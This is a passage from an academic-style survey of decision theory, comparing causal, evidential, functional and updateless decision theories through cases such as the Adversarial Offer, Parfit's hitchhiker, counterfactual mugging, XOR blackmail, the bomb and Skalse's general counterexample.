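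The seller can also take precautions against a coin toss. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts one, the buyer may suspect that they are empty and keep his money. She does better to watch him and remove the money if he tosses a coin. Tossing then causes a loss of about $1, so CDT rejects it, and he is left with the same three options as before.

### Changing what the buyer believes

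The argument above works for any credences, so it still applies if the buyer deliberates to equilibrium instead of acting on his first evaluation, as defenders of equilibrium deliberation will say he should. If the boxes are alike, he will end up evenly divided between B1 and B2 and certain that he will buy one of them. Each is then worth at least $1.50 to him. But the box he buys will still contain only $0.75 on average, unless the seller can't predict which one he will finally pick.

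Requiring a ratifiable option doesn't help either. If the buyer supposes he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he supposes he will buy neither, both are probably full, so buying one looks better. Tossing a fair coin to choose a box would be ratifiable, unless the seller leaves both boxes empty when she predicts a toss. In that case, if he supposes he will toss the coin, he would rather keep his money.

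In the Frustrater case, CDT rejects an envelope containing $40 in favour of one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, proposes a different defence of CDT in this case. He agrees that equilibrium deliberation alone rules out the envelope, but he thinks the envelope appeals to people because they are averse to risk. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, which lets an agent give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for example by squaring that chance. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, deliberation then settles when the agent is about 85% confident that she will take the envelope. Causalists who think such risk aversion is irrational can instead dismiss the intuition that favours the envelope.

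Squaring the chances can also protect the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. If he thinks each box has a 50% chance of containing $3, he values it at 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 and keeps his money. But a more accurate seller can still get him to buy by offering a larger prize. Suppose she predicts correctly 90% of the time and puts in $5 instead of $3. He must still think that at least one box has a 50% or higher chance of being full, so he values that box at 0.25 × $5 = $1.25 or more and buys, although the box he buys contains only $0.50 on average.

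Oesterheld and Conitzer think imprecise credences are a better repair. The buyer could consider several sets of credences, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. He would then buy neither box. This keeps causal dominance, and therefore two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but gives up the rule that he should maximize expected utility.

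### What a sure loss proves

Another reply is that being exploitable by a good predictor doesn't make someone irrational. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines her, a causalist would pay to bind herself to take one box, but afterwards she would take both. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this isn't a strong objection to CDT, because in between she loses her influence over what is in the box, which explains the change. Nothing comparable happens to their buyer between Monday and Tuesday. They also point out that Dutch books are among the most influential arguments for maximizing expected utility, so it would be odd for a causalist who relies on those arguments to ignore this one.

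In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer agrees that CDT is false but denies that a sure loss proves it. He discusses a version of Ahmed's betting problem. A transparent box contains $10. An opaque box contains $50 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a debt of $50 if he expected her to take both. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on whether the predictor was right. She wins $25 or loses $75 if she bets that he was right, and wins $75 or loses $25 if she bets that he was wrong.

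| | Opaque box contains $50 | Opaque box contains a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet he was right | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet he was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet he was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet he was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, and at first she thinks the $50 and the debt are equally likely. She knows she will bet that he was right, since that bet is worth 0.9 × $25 − 0.1 × $75 = $15. CDT therefore values taking one box at 0.5 × $75 − 0.5 × $125 = −$25 and taking both at −$15. She takes both and loses $15 for certain, although taking one box and betting that he was wrong would have guaranteed her a gain of $25.

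Spencer finds nothing irrational in this. Given the agent's credences at the start, taking both boxes is better whichever bet she makes later. Her credences change once she has chosen, and betting that the predictor was right is then better whichever boxes she took. Her earlier and later selves are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so two rational choices can together produce a bad result.

Spencer's own argument against CDT uses a case he calls Two Rooms. In the first room, the agent gets $35. In the second, she faces the Frustrater and can take either an envelope that is sure to contain $40 or one of the boxes. A causalist knows that she would take a box and probably find it empty, so she enters the first room. Her choice violates what Spencer calls the Guaranteed Principle, which says that a rational agent prefers a decision in which she knows that some option would yield a given sum to one in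 which every option yields less.

Her choice can't be excused as a Prisoner's Dilemma between her earlier and later selves. If she thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, both selves value each box at $50 and the envelope at $40, so they agree that every option in the second room is better than $35. The excuse also fails for the buyer who pays $0.20 to avoid the Adversarial Offer. On both Monday and Tuesday, he values at least one purchase at $0.50 or more and buying nothing at $0, and both are better than losing $0.20.

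Spencer thinks that it is reasonable for these agents to protect themselves from their own later choices, but that a perfectly rational agent would never need to. A causalist can deny the second claim, since she already accepts that rational choices may predictably turn out badly when a predictor is involved. She then has to give up the attractive idea that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options.

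### Three boxes in a cycle

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow constructs a decision that causes trouble for CDT and many of its proposed successors. He assumes only that an agent whose only options are A and B must choose B if it has the higher causal expected utility whichever one she chooses. Benchmark theory, tournament decision theory and equilibrium versions of CDT all accept this assumption.

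The agent may take one of three boxes. A predictor has put $100 in one of them and a bill for $100 in another:

| | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

He is right 80% of the time, and each of the two possible mistakes has a 10% chance. Suppose that C is unavailable, and let a be her credence that she will take A. Then

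CDT(A) = 70a − 70

CDT(B) = 70a.

B is worth $70 more than A whatever a is, so she must take B. By the same calculation, she must take C if her only options are B and C, and A if her only options are A and C.

Now suppose all three boxes are available and at least one, say A, is permissible. She was forbidden to take A when B was the only alternative, so adding C has made a forbidden option permissible. This seems to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The same problem arises if the permissible box is B or C.

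CDT also seems to treat a choice made in one step differently from the same choice made in two. Suppose an agent who follows CDT must first accept or refuse A, and chooses between B and C if she refuses. She knows that she would then take C, so her choice is between A and C, and CDT requires her to accept A. If she is offered B first instead, she knows that she would take A after refusing, so CDT requires her to accept B. Now suppose she chooses among all three at once. If CDT permits her to take B, it seems that it should also permit her to refuse A and then take B. If CDT does not permit her to take B, it seems that it should permit her to refuse B when it is offered first. CDT forbids both refusals, so it conflicts with one of these principles whether or not it permits B in the single choice.

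This behaviour costs her money. Suppose an assistant will fetch the box she names, and the predictor has forecast which box the assistant will finally take. When she names A, the assistant rules out C and offers to switch to B for $60. B looks $70 better to her, so she pays. The assistant has a similar offer ready if she names B or C, and she pays even if she knows about the offers in advance. The box she ends up with is worth $0 on average, so she loses $60 on average, although she could have had the same box for nothing. An evidentialist values the boxes equally and never pays to switch.

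Gallow nevertheless defends the causalist's choices. He replies to the first two problems that the choice between A and B isn't really part of the choice among A, B and C. He gives the example of a woman whose boss offers her soda or beer. She takes soda to avoid looking like a drunkard, but if the boss also offers whiskey, she takes beer. The offer of whiskey changes what ordering a beer would convey, so whiskey isn't an irrelevant alternative.

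It is hard to say what makes C relevant, since adding it doesn't change the payoffs of A and B or what choosing either of them indicates about the prediction. One could count a smaller decision as part of a larger one only if the agent has the same credences about what she will do in both, but then the independence principle would hardly ever apply. When A and B are her only options, her credences in choosing them add up to 1, so they could match her credences in the three-box decision only if she was certain not to take C.

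Gallow proposes instead that a new option is relevant if it forms a cycle of pairwise preferences with the old ones. The agent prefers C to B and A to C, so adding C gives her a new reason to prefer A to B. On this view, neither principle applies to the three boxes, so CDT doesn't violate them there. Someone who found the principles convincing without this exception may suspect that Gallow chose it to save the theory. The exception also doesn't cover the cases where duplicate options can change standard CDT's advice. Those cases involve no cycle, so CDT still violates the independence principle.

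Redefining what counts as part of a decision doesn't recover the $60. Gallow accepts that loss as an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons", in which the agent's earlier and later selves each choose rationally but can't coordinate. He acknowledges that a causalist who says this can no longer use Wells's argument that evidentialists are irrational because they predictably lose money over a series of choices. The reply also doesn't apply to the original Adversarial Offer, because the buyer there makes only one choice.

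## Choosing acts or choosing policies

Some theorists think that a causalist who predictably loses money over a series of choices should instead work out which policy has the best results and follow it. A policy is a plan that specifies what to do in every situation she might face. The best policy sometimes requires an act that looks bad when the time comes to do it.

### Paying the driver and paying the predictor

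Parfit's hitchhiker, a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is the more familiar example. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He can't make her pay, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

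| Her policy | He judges her correctly (99%) | He misjudges her (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on arrival | rescued, pays: −$1,000 | left to die: −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Keep the money | left to die: −$1,000,000 | rescued, pays nothing: $0 | −$990,000 |

The policy of paying is better by $979,010. But once she is safe in the city, paying would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. CDT therefore recommends keeping the money. So does EDT, because she already knows that the driver rescued her, and paying would not be evidence of anything good. If she can foresee this in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave her there.

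Many people think she should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the case with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full. Like the hitchhiker, the agent already has something worth $1,000,000 and must decide whether to give up $1,000, but the most common view is that she should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the cases differently because the hitchhiker would be betraying someone who saved her life, and conclude that we shouldn't trust such intuitions much. But if gratitude is what makes paying the driver seem right, the hitchhiker case doesn't support paying when only money is at stake.

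In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) describes a case in which the agent is asked to pay although she has received no benefit and has nothing to be grateful for. A perfectly honest predictor tells her that he tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, so he is asking her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he had predicted that she would pay on tails. She knew nothing about this before the toss and will never meet him again.

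The value of the policy of paying is

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the value of the policy of refusing is $0. But the coin has landed tails, so the act of paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Both CDT and EDT recommend refusing, although, as the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, both would favour agreeing if someone asked her beforehand. With enough warning, she could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if she ever refused. Nesov gives her no warning, so she has to decide without one.

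People's answers depend on the framing. According to a wiki entry also called *Counterfactual Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people would agree to pay if such predictors were a regular part of their environment. But paying would then have an ordinary benefit, because someone who expects many tosses can expect to collect $10,000 on about half of them. In Nesov's case there is only one toss, and the person asked to pay has already lost it.

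### How FDT and updateless decision theory work

FDT treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Both will display 7,336, though neither causes the other to do so. They think the agent and an accurate predictor are related in a similar way, because the predictor has a model of how the agent decides. They say that when two systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on it.

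An agent who follows FDT evaluates an option in three steps:

1. She supposes that her decision procedure, given her situation, outputs that option.
2. She changes whatever depends on that output, including accurate predictions of it, and holds everything else fixed.
3. She calculates the expected utility of the result.

She then chooses the option with the highest value. In the notation used for CDT and EDT,

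FDT(A) = sum over all states S of Cr(S | do(procedure outputs A)) × u(A, S).

The word "do" means that she supposes the output is set to A, rather than treating this as something she has learned. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that CDT can take the same form, except that a causalist supposes a change in her act and leaves earlier predictions as they are.

When the hitchhiker reaches the city, she considers what would have happened if her decision procedure's output there were "keep the money". The driver would probably have noticed and left her in the desert, so FDT recommends paying. In the smoking lesion case, the lesion doesn't model how anyone decides, so its presence doesn't depend on the output of the smoker's procedure. FDT therefore recommends smoking, as CDT does.

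Updateless decision theory (UDT) is an earlier relative of FDT. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, introduced it by asking how an AI's decision algorithm should choose an output, given its own source code and an input that contains all its memories and sensory data. A later version ranks whole policies. As *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011) sets it out, the algorithm first calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, before it takes any input into account:

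EU(f) = sum over all histories E of M(f, E) × U(E).

Here M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The algorithm selects the mapping with the highest total. When it receives an input, it does what that mapping prescribes.

The theory is "updateless" because observations never change the probabilities used to rank policies. In counterfactual mugging, the agent compares an expected value of $4,950 for paying with $0 for refusing, chooses the policy of paying, and hands over $100 when she hears that the coin landed tails. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also ranks policies, which also recommends paying if it uses the probabilities from before the toss.

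MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that choosing policies by one's original probabilities means ignoring what one has learned. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but found after tasting both kinds that she prefers hummus, would still have to order avocado. Abram Demski, a defender of UDT, answers that a policy may prescribe different acts for different observations. Even by her original probabilities, the policy "order whichever I turn out to like" beats "always order avocado", so she should order hummus.

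Deciding which original probabilities to use is harder. One of Nesov's readers imagined a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay the first. Suppose the agent will meet exactly one of them, and the chance that it is the second is p. The policy of paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Another reader replied that once the first predictor has appeared, the agent can be nearly certain that he is the one who exists. But UDT ranks policies without updating on observations, so the agent needs the probabilities from before he appeared. If she had never thought about such predictors, it is unclear what those probabilities were.

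### XOR blackmail

In both cases so far, CDT and EDT agree with each other. XOR blackmail separates them. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised the case, whose name comes from the logical term for "exactly one of two". The agent has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of these is true:

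- There are no termites, and she will pay when she receives the letter.
- There are termites, and she will not pay when she receives it.

The letter explains all this. Suppose that his predictions are perfect and the chance of termites is 5%.

| Her policy | Termites (5%) | No termites (95%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | no letter: −$1,000,000 | letter, pays: −$1,000 | −$50,950 |
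| Refuse if the letter comes | letter: −$1,000,000 | no letter: $0 | −$50,000 |

Now suppose she has received the letter. If she pays, she can be certain that there are no termites, so EDT values paying at −$1,000. If she refuses, she can be certain that there are termites, so EDT values refusing at −$1,000,000 and recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't get rid of termites and costs $1,000. FDT agrees with CDT here. Her procedure's output affects whether the letter is sent but not whether the house is infested. (The calculation in *Cheating Death in Damascus* subtracts the $1,000 in every state, so refusing comes out ahead by $1,000 and not by $950.)

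An evidentialist can point out that everyone who gets the letter and pays has a sound house, but that is because the predictor sends payers the letter only if their houses are sound. Before any letter arrives, an evidentialist's policy is no evidence about termites, so she would want to bind herself to refuse. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that the tickle defence, which reconciles EDT with smoking by appeal to the agent's knowledge of her own desires, doesn't help here. Even if she knows exactly what she wants, paying would still be evidence that the house is sound.

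### The bomb

So far, FDT has recommended making small payments and refusing to pay blackmail. In MacAskill's bomb case, it recommends something much worse, taking a box that contains a bomb. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left box contains the bomb, and taking it will burn her slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. He made one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. He left a note saying he had predicted she would take the right box. She is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect and will never face another predictor.

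If her procedure's output were "left", the simulation would also have taken the left box, and the predictor would not have put a bomb in it. FDT therefore recommends taking the left box to save $100, even though it contains the bomb. CDT and EDT both recommend the right box. MacAskill says that FDT violates a very basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who knows what state she is in and what each act will yield should choose the act that yields the most utility.

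Demski replies that we should judge the choice by the probabilities from before the prediction. Let D be the number of dollars whose loss would be as bad for her as death. If she takes the left box even when she sees a bomb there, she will meet a bomb once in 10^24 cases, so her expected loss is D ÷ 10^24 dollars. If her policy is to take the right box, she will almost certainly pay $100. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless D is more than 10^26. For Demski, objecting that she burns to death is like objecting to a bet with excellent odds after it has lost. He adds that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that a description that starts with the bomb in view leaves this out.

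The comparison with a lost bet is imperfect because a gambler who has lost usually can't get her stake back, while this agent can still save her life for $100. One can therefore agree that the policy was a good bet but deny that she should now carry it out.

A commenter on MacAskill's post also points out that the verdict depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, the agent can adopt a policy of taking the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one contains a bomb. The predictor will nearly always leave the left box empty for an agent with this policy, so UDT recommends the right box if she sees a bomb. The conflict arises only if the simulation saw a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, stipulates that it did. In that version, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. As in Neal's argument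 about Newcomb's problem, this gives her no reason to take the left box if she cares only about herself. The commenter says UDT can't accommodate such selfishness because it assigns utilities to whole histories without marking which person in them is "me".

### Blackmail for a dollar

*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) gives a more ordinary example. An agent can pay a blackmailer $1 to keep a secret that would ruin her, and she is certain that nothing like this will happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because a blackmailer who is good at predicting people would probably have left her alone if she were someone who refuses. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because she is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

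One defender of FDT replied that the person facing the blackmailer's demand might be a hypothetical version of the agent, whose behaviour determines whether anyone blackmails the real agent. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

He also challenges the claim that FDT leads to better results. Suppose having children would make the agent miserable, but she would rather be miserable than not exist. She believes her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, she would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. But she exists whatever she chooses, so a causalist in her position would not have children and would have a better life. Whether this counts against FDT's claim to do best in fair problems depends on whether this problem counts as fair.

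Schwarz thinks a simpler way to design people who resist blackmail is to change what they care about. A proud causalist who would rather be ruined than submit will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. A causalist who cares about her twin as much as herself will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Changes like these give a causalist many of FDT's practical advantages without a new theory of rational choice. She would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise.

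### Supposing that a fixed function has a different output

If a function outputs "pay" for some input, it does so of necessity, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is necessarily 7,336. When an agent who follows FDT considers refusing, she therefore has to suppose something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of what would follow from such a supposition, and call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. Schwarz explains why it is hard to supply one:

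- When mathematicians suppose something false in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows from it. Everything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT actually recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full.
- If the agent remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while she supposes something they rule out, her credences violate the laws of probability.
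- It isn't clear whether she should hold the function's outputs in other decisions fixed. If she doesn't, FDT may recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different decision.

MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about which systems compute the same function. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, and different algorithms if it means the same thing. He thinks the physical facts don't settle which description is correct, so FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary interpretation even when a predictor simulates the agent.

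Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about open conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Similarly, an agent who is still deliberating may not know what her procedure will output. But the theory still lacks a rule for which other facts she should change when she supposes a particular output. Demski concedes that this difficulty would seem damning if another theory could avoid it. He doubts that any can, because a computer program that can prove what it will do must also evaluate options it can prove it won't take, whether it follows CDT, EDT or FDT.

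Ranking policies doesn't always require such suppositions. In counterfactual mugging, Nesov stipulates how the predictor responds to each policy, which is enough to calculate the $4,950. Demski makes a similar point about problems that one can draw as a single-player game tree, where UDT recommends the strategy with the highest expected value at the start of the game. Someone who rejects FDT because of its impossible suppositions therefore still has to decide whether to carry out the best plan.

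### Whether a good plan binds the agent later

Before FDT had a name, the philosophers David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Christopher Meacham wrote about whether a rational agent must carry out a plan that it was rational to adopt. *Cheating Death in Damascus* lists Gauthier and Meacham among those who had proposed ideas related to FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational for the hitchhiker to bind herself to pay, it is also rational to act as if she had. The driver rescues people who will predictably pay, whether or not anything forces them to. Binding oneself also takes foresight and may be expensive. They also think the correct theory should endorse its own use. CDT does not, because a causalist who could rewrite her own decision procedure would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind. Joyce and Simon Burgess accept this result and hold that such inconsistency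 over time can be rational.

As in Newcomb's problem, a causalist can reply that she can influence the driver only by binding herself beforehand. MacAskill therefore proposes evaluating acts and dispositions separately, each by its own effects. On this view, the hitchhiker should be the sort of person who pays, but keeping the money is still the right act. Demski objects that the best decision procedure should select the best policies, which should select the best acts. MacAskill can answer that this assumes the point in dispute, since he denies that the best policy always consists of the best acts.

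*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that FDT's recommendations are easier to accept if we treat them as a way of cooperating with one's past self, which it considers separate from decision theory. This fits the hitchhiker well, because she can resolve in the desert to pay and then keep her resolution. It fits the other cases less well, because the agent in counterfactual mugging had made no plan before the predictor asked for her money, and MacAskill doesn't say that the agent with the bomb had made one. UDT needs a stronger principle to recommend paying the $100 or taking the left box, namely that agents must carry out the plan they would have made if they had considered the problem in advance. Someone who thinks we should carry out only plans we have actually made can pay the driver, refuse the predictor and avoid the bomb.

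## A problem that can be built against any decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some theory, perhaps FDT, may do at least as well as every rival in all fair problems, roughly those that reward agents for what they do and not for which theory they follow. Skalse (2021) argues in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* that no theory can do this. For any theory X, he describes a problem in which agents who follow X aren't guaranteed to do as well as agents who follow some other theory.

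An agent may take either of two boxes, but not both. The clear box holds $1,000. If X permits taking the opaque box in this very decision, the opaque box is empty. Otherwise it holds $2,000. The agent knows this rule. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option, which leaves three cases. In each of them we can describe a rival theory, Y:

| X permits | Opaque box holds | Follower of X gets | Y recommends | Follower of Y gets |
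|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clear box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque box | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | Clear box | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | Clear box | $1,000 |

If X permits only one box, Y recommends the other, and Y's followers end up $1,000 richer than X's. If X permits both, a follower of X might take the clear box and do as well as a follower of Y, but X also permits her to take the empty one.

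Recommending a random choice doesn't help X. In Dicing with Death, the coin is useful because Death can't foresee how it will land, but here the contents of the box depend on what X permits, not on what the agent does. If X permits her to take the opaque box with a probability p above zero, the box is empty, and she gets $1,000 × (1 − p) on average. With a fair coin that is $500, while a follower of Y gets $1,000.

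Suppose a defender of X adds a clause so that it does as well as Y with these boxes. This gives a new theory, X+, and someone can prepare another pair of boxes by consulting X+ instead. If X's advice depends on the agent's initial credences, whoever prepares the boxes can consult X as it applies to an agent with those credences.

The example doesn't need a predictor. Whoever fills the boxes only has to work out what X permits, which must be possible if anyone can follow X. They needn't know who will choose or which theory the chooser follows. Everyone finds the same money in the same boxes, so the causalist reply to the argument from wealth in Newcomb's problem doesn't apply here.

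Suppose X is FDT. If the agent's decision procedure output "opaque", FDT would permit taking the opaque box, so the box would be empty. If it output "clear", she would get $1,000. FDT therefore recommends the clear box, so the opaque box holds $2,000. A causalist who can reconstruct this reasoning takes the opaque box.

### A contradiction from the same boxes

Skalse compares X with a rival, but his boxes also yield a contradiction that involves only X. The following derivation is not in his paper. Assume that:

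- X always permits at least one option.
- The agent knows what X permits in the decision she faces.
- If she knows what each option pays, X permits only options with the largest payoff.

Suppose that X permits the opaque box. The agent knows this, so she knows that the box is empty and that the clear box pays $1,000 more. X then doesn't permit the opaque box, which contradicts the supposition, so X can't permit it. The agent knows this too, so she knows that the opaque box holds $2,000, and X can't permit the clear box either. X then permits nothing, contrary to the first assumption. A theory that permits exactly the options with the largest known payoff therefore can't have a verdict here that the agent knows.

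The contradiction arises only for theories that respond to what the agent knows about the money. A comment on *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 post on the online forum LessWrong, invents an "alphabetic decision theory", which chooses the option whose description comes first in the alphabet. That theory recommends the clear box, so the opaque box holds $2,000 and anyone who follows the theory leaves that money behind. This is not paradoxical, because the theory ignores payoffs.

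People who accept rational dilemmas, such as ratificationists who permit neither city in Death in Damascus, can drop the first assumption. The opaque box is then full because X doesn't permit taking it, so anyone who takes it gets $2,000 by acting irrationally.

FDT drops the third assumption. A follower of FDT who has worked out that it recommends the clear box knows that the opaque box contains $2,000, but she takes the clear box anyway. This violates MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, as does taking the box with the bomb.

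A causalist is more likely to drop the second assumption. Let q be the agent's credence that CDT forbids the opaque box. That box is worth $2,000q to her, so CDT recommends the clear box if q is below 0.5 and the opaque box if it is above 0.5. Suppose she starts with q = 0.3. CDT recommends the clear box, but once she notices this, q rises to 1 and CDT recommends the opaque box. If the person who filled the boxes consulted CDT as it applies to her initial credences, she now collects $2,000. If he consulted CDT as it applies to her final credences, she can never settle on a correct view of what CDT permits. The causalist avoids the contradiction only by leaving the agent ignorant of what her own theory recommends.

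### What makes a problem fair

One could reply to Skalse that his problem is unfair to X, so it doesn't matter that X does badly in it. This doesn't resolve the contradiction, which doesn't depend on comparing X with anything. But it could save the claim that some theory does best in all fair problems, if fairness can be defined in a way that excludes Skalse's boxes but keeps Newcomb's problem.

Some problems are clearly unfair. *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the opaque box is empty if the agent follows timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT, and holds $1 million otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who gives $1 million to anyone who follows EDT. The million doesn't depend on what the agent chooses in either case, so we can't use these problems to judge which theory makes better decisions.

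Several definitions of a fair problem rule out such cases:

- *Problematic Problems for TDT* requires the reward to depend on the agent's choices in the problem, and not on her method of choosing or on her choices in other problems.
- Yudkowsky and Soares require that her beliefs be accurate and that the outcome depend only on her behaviour in the problem at hand.
- According to a commenter on the LessWrong post, Yudkowsky's earlier work on TDT counts a test as fair if it considers only what the agent does and what others predict she will do.

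Skalse's problem is fair by all these definitions. The agent has accurate beliefs about how the boxes work, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets whatever is in it, whichever theory she follows.

Yudkowsky and Soares present their definition as informal, and they discuss a similar difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The original always loses this game, while agents who follow other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to FDT, although the punishment depends only on behaviour. They think we should compare FDT's performance in this game with CDT's in one that punishes people for acting like a CDT agent. But they don't know how to find the matching game in general.

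Skalse's boxes can easily be changed to treat everyone alike. Suppose a predictor puts $2,000 in the opaque box if he expects the agent to take the clear one, and otherwise leaves the opaque box empty. If he is always right, people who take the clear box get $1,000 and people who take the opaque box get nothing, so no theory can do better than to recommend the clear box. This suggests a stricter definition of a fair problem, in which the payoffs may depend on what the agent herself does or would do, but not on what some fixed theory recommends.

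However, this definition also excludes ordinary decisions. Suppose most drivers in a city follow X, and the agent wants to take the emptier of two roads. Which road is emptier depends on what X recommends. If X recommends the same road to everyone, its followers sit in traffic, while anyone who can work out its advice takes the other road. Nobody has set out to punish followers of X, and a theory of rational choice should be able to guide a driver's choice of road.

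Another commenter on the LessWrong post proposes that a problem is unfair to an agent when the most that agent can win is less than the most any possible agent can win. By that standard, Skalse's problem is unfair to FDT, whose followers can get at most $1,000 if they all choose alike. But calling a theory unbeaten in fair problems then means little more than that it does as well as it can. A causalist could use the same standard to dismiss Newcomb's problem, by arguing that a predictable two-boxer can get at most $1,000.

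### Whether followers of different theories face the same problem

Skalse also considers the reply that followers of X and Y are not facing the same problem. *Problematic Problems for TDT* gives an example that makes this reply plausible. A truthful predictor presents the usual two boxes from Newcomb's problem. He says that he has already simulated a follower of TDT facing this problem, and that he put $1 million in the opaque box only if the simulated agent took one box.

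A follower of TDT reasons that her choice will match the simulated agent's, so she takes one box and gets $1 million. Everyone else can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so they take both and get $1,001,000. If the clear box instead holds just under $1 million, they get almost twice as much as she does.

Some commenters object that everyone except the follower of TDT has information she lacks, because they know they are not the simulated agent. One suggests that she could get the same information from a trivial difference, such as a comment in her source code that the simulated program doesn't contain, and then safely take both boxes. But each variant of TDT would still do badly in a problem that simulates that variant. Variants that treated such small differences as important might also stop cooperating with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

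To make the reply precise, Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two decision situations can be equivalent:

- They are physically equivalent if they have the same states, options, consequences and utilities.
- They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before they choose.
- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents have the same credence in every proposition.

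Followers of X and Y who open Skalse's boxes are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if they know which theory they follow, they have different credences about the opaque box, conditional on taking it. Taking it suggests to a follower of X that X permits this and that the box is empty, but it doesn't suggest this to a follower of Y. If only epistemically equivalent situations count as the same problem, nobody has outperformed X's followers in the problem they face.

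This would also complicate comparisons between decision theories in Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist who knows her theory can predict that she will take only the opaque box and infer that it is probably full. A causalist can predict that she will take both boxes and infer that the opaque one is probably empty. Because they start with different beliefs, they face different problems, and the evidentialist can't argue that her theory did better on the same problem. Skalse notes that they could still face the same problem if they couldn't predict their own choices.

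The requirement also seems too strict. Two people who know that they follow different theories never have the same credence in every proposition, since they disagree at least about which theory they follow. The requirement would therefore prevent us from comparing even their choices about umbrellas. We could relax it by counting only credences that matter to the payoffs. But if the followers of X and Y both know what X permits, they agree about what is in each box, and Skalse's comparison still holds. A defender of X can keep the reply only by saying that X's followers don't know what X permits, which means dropping the second assumption in the derivation above.

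A commenter describes a variant that makes it still harder to appeal to a difference in beliefs. The predictor tossed a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a follower of CDT or a follower of TDT. As before, he filled the opaque box only if the simulated agent took one box. Followers of CDT take both boxes and followers of TDT take one, so the opaque box has a 50% chance of being full, and followers of both theories can know this. On average, followers of CDT get 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000, and followers of TDT get $500,000.

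Another commenter replies that the mistake here is still CDT's, although it costs followers of CDT less than it costs followers of TDT. If followers of CDT also took one box, the opaque box would always be full and everyone would get $1 million. If followers of TDT took both boxes instead, everyone would get $1,000. So a follower of TDT can end up poorer than a follower of CDT and still have no reason to switch to CDT.

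### Being right and earning less

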